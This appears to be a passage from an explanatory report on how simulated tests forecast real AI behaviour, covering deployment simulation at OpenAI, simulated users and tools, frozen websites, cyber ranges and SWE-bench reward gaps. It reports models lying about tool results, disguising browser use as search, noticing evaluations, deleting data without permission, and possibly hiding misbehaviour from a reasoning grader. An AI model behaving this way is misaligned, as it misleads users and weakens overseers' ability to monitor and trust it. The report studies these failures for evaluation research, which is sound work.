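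Most simulator developers publish a different correlation, which compares the average scores of different policies in simulation and reality. SureSim depends instead on whether a single policy succeeds and fails in the same individual cases in both. A simulator could rank eight policies perfectly and still be useless for this correction if each policy succeeded equally often in both settings but from unrelated starting positions. Ranawaka and colleagues matched the range of positions between simulation and reality, but not always the exact positions, so their published success rates don't show how well SureSim would work with their simulator.

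Pairing helps less with rare failures, because a few hundred paired trials will probably contain none, and the measured correction will then be zero.

### Bounding the error

Testers can also use past comparisons to put a limit on the next error. Policies A, B and C had performance gaps of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20. If a fourth policy comes from the same source as these three, so that any of the four is equally likely to have the largest gap, there is at most a one in four chance that its gap will exceed 0.30. In general, the largest of *n* past gaps will cover the next one with a probability of at least

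*n*/(*n* + 1)

This bound holds for any pattern of simulator errors, so the tester doesn't need to explain why the simulator is wrong. If the fourth policy scores 0.9 in simulation, the tester can say with at least 75% confidence that its real success rate is 0.6 or higher. That may be enough to approve a laundry-sorting robot.

A 95% confidence level would require 19 earlier policies, more than twice as many as RoboWorld compared. The tester can get more data by comparing tasks or starting conditions instead of policies, but the bound then applies to a new task or starting condition for the same policy. The bound also assumes that the new case is like the old ones. The policies that learned only from simulated demonstrations violated this assumption, and a developer who trains the next policy in the simulator used to test it will violate the assumption again.

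## Can a simulation forecast how often a model will misbehave?

A company that replaces its chatbot every few months has a large record of how people used the previous version and can replay it to the next one. In June 2026 Williams and colleagues reported using this method, which they call *deployment simulation*, to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. They compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release, so the study tests whether a simulation can predict both how often models misbehave and how they rank.

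### Replaying old conversations

The researchers pick user messages at random from conversations with the current model and delete everything after each chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. If a customer of the shop had asked about a kettle, then delivery, then a refund, the replay might stop at the delivery question and replace only that answer.

An automated audit searches the new replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They write a grading prompt for each item on the list and then stop changing the prompts. GPT-5 Thinking, a language model, uses these prompts to label the replies, and the share of replies with a given label is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model.

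The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, including hateful content and lying about what a tool had returned. The researchers also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

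The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's. The other used OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. To turn a score on these prompts into a rate, the researchers fitted a line to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so this second forecast was a weak baseline.

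### Large changes and small ones

These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
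| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers could compare it with the challenging prompts in 27 cases (nine kinds of disallowed content in each of three releases). In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

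The two methods differed in only five of those 13 cases. Three of the five concern extremism. No model had failed the challenging prompts on that topic, so the prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. This is a fair criticism of the prompts, because a test that no model fails gives no warning. But it leaves only two cases in which the prompts predicted the wrong direction and the simulation predicted the right one. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the prompts were right in nine and the simulation in eight.

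Before release, a company knows only which changes the simulation predicts, not which rates will actually change a lot. The simulation's accuracy when it predicts a large change is therefore a better guide to how far the company can trust such a warning. In the table of results that Williams and colleagues published, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the direction was right in ten of those 12, which is still a good result.

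Across all 60 forecasts for the three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a log scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it mentioned being in an evaluation, and almost any sensible forecast would reflect a difference that large. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that assume nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

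The "no change" forecast was harder to beat. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score (the negative log-likelihood) was slightly worse. To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers swapped the two methods' scores in every possible combination of categories. In 66% of the combinations, the simulation did at least as well as it had with the actual scores (*p* = 0.66), so the test provides no evidence that the simulation was better than "no change".

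This result depends heavily on two common behaviours. The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools almost perfectly, while the "no change" forecast was too low by a factor of three. For fabricated facts, the "no change" forecast was close and the simulation's was too low by a factor of 2.5. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average.

The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation in the first group, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5× there and by less in the other 9.

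The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but it tripled. The forecast was 21 times too low. The researchers say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the simulation forecast large changes successfully but omits that it failed to beat a forecast of "no change" overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* does the same.

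### Forecasts revised after release

Researchers preregister a study by recording their forecasts and planned tests in advance, so that they can't adjust them to fit the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, included a first set of forecasts as a pilot, and Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and scoring rules the next day. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, more than six weeks after release. According to their paper, nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April, so the revised forecasts were blind.

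After looking at the results, the researchers found two mistakes. One, in the calculation for the challenging prompts, had made those forecasts look worse than they were. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look much worse. The paper reports the comparison at each stage:

| Version | Beat "no change" | *p* | Beat challenging prompts | *p* |
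|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation did not significantly beat "no change" at any stage. The evidence that it beats the challenging prompts is weaker than 0.047 suggests, because the researchers made the final corrections after seeing the results, and they caution against treating this figure as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones from around the time of release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

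Making the simulation more realistic did not improve every forecast. In its system card, OpenAI predicted 46.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the real rate of 63.4.

### Old conversations or a poor imitation of ChatGPT?

A forecast can fail because people have started to use the new model differently, or because the simulated ChatGPT differs from the real one. After release, the researchers could separate these causes by having GPT-5.4 also continue conversations from its own deployment. The ratio of forecast to real rates is then the product of two other ratios:

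forecast/real = (*r*<sub>old</sub>/*r*<sub>new</sub>) × (*r*<sub>new</sub>/real)

*r*<sub>old</sub> is the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast, and *r*<sub>new</sub> is the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's. The first ratio measures the *prefix error*, which comes from using old conversation openings, and the second measures the *environment error*, which comes from every other difference between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. The two errors can cancel out, as they did in the mock shop with overly polite customers and unreliable software.

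The researchers had expected old conversations to cause more of the error than they did. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking (21/2.5 is 8.4). The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the live service, a problem they have since addressed.

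This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will do. The company can also measure the environment error before release by simulating the old model on that model's own conversations and comparing the results with its known real rates. For GPT-5.2, the simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4.

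But the correction is less useful than this example suggests. Across all nine kinds of disallowed content in the published comparison, it improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves the one for extremism about the same. The typical error falls only from about 1.5× to 1.4×. An environment can distort two models' behavior differently, especially if one of them uses a tool that the simulation imitates badly.

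OpenAI has since adopted a similar approach. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, with a simulation of GPT-5.5. It forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a 40% fall in harmful replies about mental health. The test for these changes would also flag about one in ten categories that had not changed. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median environment error was 1.2× for disallowed content, and the errors were mostly consistent with chance. For misaligned behaviour, the median was 1.5×, and chance was unlikely to explain several of the errors.

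The system card also says that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. A company can use past forecast errors to put a limit on the next one only if they came from a similar simulation, so it loses this track record whenever it substantially improves the simulation.

Old conversations may cause larger errors in other releases. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week within a single deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest differences were between models. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, but note that OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

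### Did the model notice?

To test evaluation awareness, the researchers showed complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each transcript came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, which means any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor it.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Standard tests |
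|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript labelled a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | up to 27% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The standard tests included exam questions and programming tasks with obvious clues that they were tests, such as a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". When the model misclassified real conversations as tests, the user was often trying out the chatbot or asking for help with homework.

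The simulation is far closer to real use than any of the standard tests. But the small difference between 5.1% and 5.4% is not due to chance, since each figure comes from more than 200,000 transcripts. In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one commenter suggested that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens less often in a simulation without simulated tools. If so, the model was less suspicious in the simulation because it encountered fewer of these problems.

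GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, so this experiment can't show whether a new model would notice that an older one wrote the earlier replies.

### Simulating the tools

An AI agent that writes software may use its tools hundreds of times in one session to read files, run programs and contact other computers. To replay such a session exactly, testers would have to restore everything the agent could reach. Letting an untested model use the live systems instead would be too dangerous.

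Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. To make the responses more realistic, they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the software project as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

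A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the judge guessed whenever it did not recognize the simulation, it recognized 77% of the simulated endings without the aids and 1% with all four.

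The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so the 49.5% figure may not hold for a different judge. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge its own sessions in July, the simulated endings won 42% of the time, which would mean the model recognized about 16% of them.

When the new model does what the old one did, the simulator can repeat the responses recorded in the original session. If the new model tries something different, such as searching for a password the old model didn't look for, the simulator has to invent more of its responses. The forecast is therefore likely to be least reliable for new behaviour, which is what testers most want to know about.

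The internal forecasts have had some success. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The simulation predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases similar in size to those predicted when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. However, some of the replayed sessions came from staff already using an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction wasn't a pure forecast.

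### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

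Forecasts based on the public conversations were least accurate for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the analysis with two more models and found errors about 37 times larger in six such categories than in the rest. Two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the models had few chances to falsely claim they had finished a long task.

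Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which can show whether the model had identified a statement as false. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but it roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, had ranked 11 of these models using invented scenarios about serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Ordinary conversations may reveal how a model would behave in a crisis. But Sheahan and Carroll also consider that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up or being too compliant.

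### Misbehaviour that nobody has listed

The forecast covers only 20 known behaviours, so the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour matters as much as the rates. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed in retrospect that an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. It was the only significant new misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. Because it was also relatively common, finding it is little evidence of how many rare behaviours the audit would miss.

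For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and worked out this threshold in advance. They assumed that the audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. They also assumed that there would be at most ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. To have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times, a behaviour must be common enough to appear 20 times on average:

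20/700,000 ≈ 0.00286%

The threshold is about one reply in 35,000. The audit found nothing new, which supports the prediction if the audit finds every behaviour that appears ten times. But a behaviour just below the threshold could occur more than 2,800 times in 100 million replies.

The threshold applies to the check after release. For the forecasts themselves, OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages and recommends other tests for anything rarer. Extrapolation can also help with rarer behaviors. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each request is to produce a harmful reply, even if the probability is tiny. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of requests increases. From 900 requests, they could forecast the risk in 90,000, generally to within a factor of ten. An error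 that large would be poor for a common harm, but it may be acceptable for one that a replay would probably never show.

### New abilities, new users

The four models in the study were similar products with similar users, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Users can change too, and a replay of the shop's old conversations would miss a rise in attempted fraud even if it reproduced the new agent's behaviour perfectly.

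The manager could correct for this by guessing how common such attempts will become and scaling up the forecast. But if the old agent could not book repairs and nobody ever asked it to, the records contain no such conversations to replay, and the manager can't work out the new agent's error rate by guessing how common they will be. Replaying single replies is similarly limited, because the customer's next message in the old record was an answer to the old agent and doesn't show how people would respond to the new one. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several exchanges.

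A new model may also be harder to grade. For many kinds of deception, the grader relies on the model's reasoning to reveal what the model intended. The same grader produces both the forecast and the measured deployment rate, so its mistakes can cancel out. If it detects only a quarter of the lies in both simulation and deployment, it might report 10 per 100,000 each time, and the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate is 40 per 100,000.

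OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reported that Astra is less likely to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that the grader now misses. Comparing real use with the forecast would not reveal this if the same grader judged both. OpenAI could check by counting actions that leave a trace whatever the model writes, such as deleting files or using someone else's password.

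## Which mismatches distort tests of language-model agents

A tester with a limited budget has to decide which flaws in a mock shop to fix first. Someone who wants an undetectable test would start with whatever gives it away. Someone who wants accurate forecasts would start with the flaw that distorts the agent's score most. In a simple case, the size of that distortion is

error in success rate = (share of real cases that the test leaves out) × (drop in success in those cases)

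Suppose the real refund system times out in 2% of conversations, and the agent then succeeds 40% of the time instead of 80%. A mock shop without timeouts overestimates the agent's success rate by 0.8 percentage points. If 30% of real customers explain themselves badly, and the agent succeeds with 60% of them instead of 80%, a test that leaves them out overestimates the rate by six percentage points.

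### Observation, action, transition and reward

Liu and colleagues take their four categories from the *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. A transition rule then determines what happens next, and a reward function scores the result. For the shop's agent, observations include customers' messages, actions are mostly uses of its tools, transitions are how software and people respond, and the reward is the grade.

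One gap can cause another. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), which applies the same scheme to agents that learn by trial and error, notes that a delayed action can also change the reward. A low score in deployment therefore doesn't show which gap came first.

Liu and colleagues report error rates for an observation gap in which users write in different languages but the tools still expect English values. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, while the rate for Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. Of the five models compared, GPT-5 had the second-highest error rate in English and the lowest in Chinese. A shop with many Chinese-speaking customers could therefore pick the wrong agent if it tested only in English. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, so testers can't predict the effect from how widely used a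 language is.

Liu and colleagues write that the mismatch is often most severe in transitions, but that changes to the reward cause the largest drops in performance. Both could be true, because a stress test measures how badly an agent copes with a mismatch, while the error in a forecast also depends on how common that mismatch is in deployment.

### Simulated customers

*Lost in Simulation* compared τ-bench's simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent throughout. The researchers first ran each of the 115 retail tasks five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, and sorted the tasks into six levels by how many of the five runs succeeded. They then took three tasks from each level and removed names and personality traits from the scripts.

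Each participant attempted four of these 18 tasks. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age bands. Participants in the other countries were aged 18 to 34. Each group had about 40 people, except AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, of whom the researchers could recruit only 22.

| Customers | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
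|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.0% | – |
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| AAVE, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The calibration error is the average absolute gap between simulated and human success rates across the six levels. For speakers of Standard American English, the simulation's overall success rate almost exactly matched the human rate, but only because errors of about 12 points at the different levels cancelled out.

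The simulation overestimated success by a factor of about 1.3 for AAVE speakers and 1.5 for the oldest group. The difference between the dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest. The difference in calibration error was largest in the middle age group. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

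The researchers conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

The conclusion about the hardest tasks is partly a result of the design, because the same five runs sorted the tasks and supplied the simulated scores. Tasks that failed all five runs have a simulated score of 0%, which can't be too high. If every true success rate were equally common, these tasks would have an average true rate of about 14%, so even a perfect simulation would appear to underestimate them. The same calculation gives 57% for tasks that succeeded in three of the five runs, still far above 39.0%. The overestimate is therefore harder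 to attribute to the design, although it comes from only three tasks.

The choice of simulator also affects an agent's measured success rate. Across all 115 tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be less polite, the calibration error fell for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans but rose for speakers of Standard American English and Nigerians.

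Zhou and colleagues, who used GPT-5.2 as the agent, found a larger overall error. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The highest simulated rate overestimates success by a factor of 1.2 and underestimates failures, which matter more to the shop, by a factor of 1.6. Most general-purpose models used to simulate customers made the agent look better than it was. Four models trained specially to imitate people made it look worse, probably because they had trouble following the scripts.

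Making one of a model's behaviors more human can make others less so. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues used their findings on such differences to write new instructions for GPT-5-mini. Some behaviors improved, but the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The human participants were also stand-ins, since they were acting out scripts. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. It attributed 28 of the human failures to the customer alone and 11 to the agent alone. For the simulated failures, the counts were 18 and 22. Real customers have no script to misread, so some of the human failures might not happen in a real shop. But real customers can be just as unclear about what they want, and a developer who studied only simulated failures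 would see too few misunderstandings.

### Simulated patients

The errors can be much larger when the user has to make the final decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose one of five kinds of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients.

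| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Tests with simulated patients overestimated how well real people would do with a chatbot. The simulated patients named a relevant condition at least 1.8 times as often as the real people, and chose the right care at least 1.3 times as often. Real people who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing care, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

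Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations with people, much less often than when they had the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read, the person's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, which is an observation gap. People then often failed to recognize the right suggestion among the wrong ones, so a test that graded the chatbot's replies instead of the person's decision would also have a reward gap.

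Simulated patients didn't show which situations people would find difficult. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and situation, the ten simulated patients all chose the right care or all chose the wrong care, whereas people's answers varied. Bean and colleagues found no relationship between the simulated and human scores for naming conditions.

These chatbots date from 2024, and the participants were imagining that they had the symptoms. The figures are evidence that a chatbot can do well with simulated patients but poorly with people, but they don't measure how large that gap is for current models.

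### Frozen and live websites

Researchers often build copies of real websites to test agents that use the web. For *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues copied 11 sites, including Amazon and Airbnb. They kept prices, dates and messages constant so that every agent would face the same task. They also logged the agent in beforehand and left out CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors.

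Some testers add back the obstacles that clean copies of websites leave out. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its artificial sites. *WAREX* (2025) simulates common website failures in three existing sets of tasks, including REAL. It reports that success rates fell significantly in all three, so agents are sensitive to this transition gap. How much a clean copy overestimates their success depends on how often real sites fail in these ways.

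A copied page can also resemble the original but give agents a different score. For *WebAnything* (2026), three people compared two systems' copies of 14 pages with the originals, without knowing which system had made which copy. The WebAnything copy preserved useful information better on ten pages, tied on three and lost on one. This comparison doesn't show whether agents succeed equally often on the copies and the originals.

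Results from live sites suggest that copies of websites are too easy. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that later studies on live sites found that agents completed far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested. But different studies use different tasks, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the error that copying causes.

Live tests also have errors. The agent in *WebFovea* (2026) answered about 55 of 100 live tasks correctly, counting its best run on each task. For 13 tasks, the stored answer was out of date or used a different definition, and for 16, the researchers' network couldn't reach the site. Without those 29 tasks, the success rate would be roughly 77%. The researchers recommend saving a dated screenshot with each stored answer.

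*Back to Basics* (2026) excluded 107 of the 643 tasks in one collection of live-website tasks and 20 of the 300 in another, because they were outdated or no agent could complete them from the researchers' network. The testing itself created obstacles, because websites checked for bots more often as requests from one address increased. To limit this, the researchers waited two minutes between runs on the same site in the second collection. An agent that places a single order from a customer's home might not meet these obstacles, so a copy of the site without bot checks could represent that use better than the live site does.

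*ClawBench* (2026) describes the choice between frozen copies and live sites as a trade-off between repeatability and realism. *TimeWarp* (2026) tries to get some of both by building several versions of the same sites, so that testers can see how an agent handles a redesign while the task stays the same. To measure the error from freezing a site, a tester would copy it and, that same day, run the same agent and tasks on both the copy and the original, with freshly checked answers. Clean copies most likely overestimate success, but without such paired runs the size of the error is unknown.

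### Networks with nobody defending them

A *cyber range* is a network of computers for practising attack and defence. Testers use ranges to see how far an AI agent could get in a break-in. If a range has no active defenders, there is a transition gap, because nobody investigates alerts or disconnects machines as they would on a defended network. There is also a reward gap if the scoring doesn't penalise the agent for setting off alarms that would end a real attack.

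A test range without defenders can overestimate how often an agent would complete a break-in, especially one with many steps. Suppose an agent completes a ten-step break-in in 60% of attempts on such a range. If defenders had a 10% chance of stopping it at each step, it would get past them 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and its success rate would fall to 21%. The undefended range would overestimate its success rate by a factor of 2.9, or 8.2 if the break-in took 20 steps. The 10% is an assumption, which testers could replace with a measurement by running the same agent on the same range with and without a defending team.

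Other omissions make a range too hard. A real organisation may have careless staff and forgotten machines that the range lacks, and a determined attacker may spend more on computing than the testers did. Results from an undefended range probably overestimate an agent's success against a well-defended target, but they aren't an upper limit on what the agent could do elsewhere.

### Code that passes tests but that nobody would merge

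The reward gap is easiest to measure in programming. *SWE-bench Verified* contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. An agent changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem. In a real project, a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed changes written by five AI models for 95 problems. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent or changing standards.

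On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems. Maintainers would have merged their changes on about 21%, or 32% after the adjustment. As ratios of test passes to acceptable changes, these are:

- without the adjustment: 56/21, or about 2.7
- with the adjustment: 56/32, or about 1.8

The adjusted ratio is uncertain, partly because it relies on only 47 human changes. Sampling error in that group alone gives a range of about 1.5 to 2.2. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

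METR does not conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a newer benchmark from the AI company Cognition that measures whether maintainers would merge a change. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on its hardest problems, 13.4%. A newer ratio can't be calculated from this score without ordinary test results for the same changes.

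Automated tests can also be too strict. METR found only one problem out of 27 where the tests had rejected a change that a maintainer would accept. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited a harder collection called SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct work because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked too little and passed incomplete work.

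The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro.

τ-bench's grader has errors in both directions too. Zhou and colleagues report that customers considered 70.6% of the conversations that it failed to be successes, and 33% of those that it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Combined with the 63.6% pass rate, these figures imply that customers would call about 68% of all conversations successful. The two totals are close, but the grader and the customers disagreed about nearly half of the individual conversations. Customers aren't perfect judges either, since someone who gets a refund against the shop's policy may be delighted.

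### Is a merge the right standard?

Maintainers' decisions in real projects depend on more than the code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that projects merged changes labelled as AI-written 6 to 12 percentage points less often than human changes. For most kinds of change, they merged unlabelled AI changes about as often as human ones. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined changes that maintainers had dismissed as low-quality AI output. Most maintainers gave no reason, and the others' reasons ranged from code that wouldn't build to "looks AI to me". METR avoided bias against AI-written changes by hiding who had written each change.

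Maintainers can also accept code that doesn't work as promised. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which AI agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for an improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Of the 28 changes with usable tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests couldn't show that the change had helped. Scores on a benchmark meant to predict whether software will run faster should be compared with measured speed instead of merges.

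### Where to spend the effort

These are the main comparisons between a simulated or automated result and a human one. A ratio above 1 means the test made the system look too good.

| Stand-in | Kind of gap | Test result | Human result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers, *Lost in Simulation* (US) | observation, transition | 50.0% | 45.2% | 1.1 |
| Simulated customers, Zhou and colleagues | observation, transition | up to 77.8% | 63.6% | up to 1.2 |
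| Simulated patients, naming a condition | observation, transition | 60.7% | under 34.5% | over 1.8 |
| Automated code tests, METR (adjusted) | reward | 56% | 32% | 1.8 |

All four ratios are above 1, but they don't justify lowering every test score by a standard amount. The error for simulated customers differs between groups of people and between easy and hard tasks, and strict code tests can make an agent look worse than it is. The ratios also don't show that rewards matter more than observations in general, because they come from different tasks and models. None of the four isolates an action gap.

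The results suggest that the shop should spend on people and grading before making its mock website more realistic. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents widely with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. The manager could choose participants who match the shop's customers in age and way of speaking, and have a clerk who knows the refund policy grade the same conversations that the program grades. For frozen websites and undefended networks, testers should pay for a paired trial first, because without one they can't tell whether a more realistic copy would change the score by one point or thirty.
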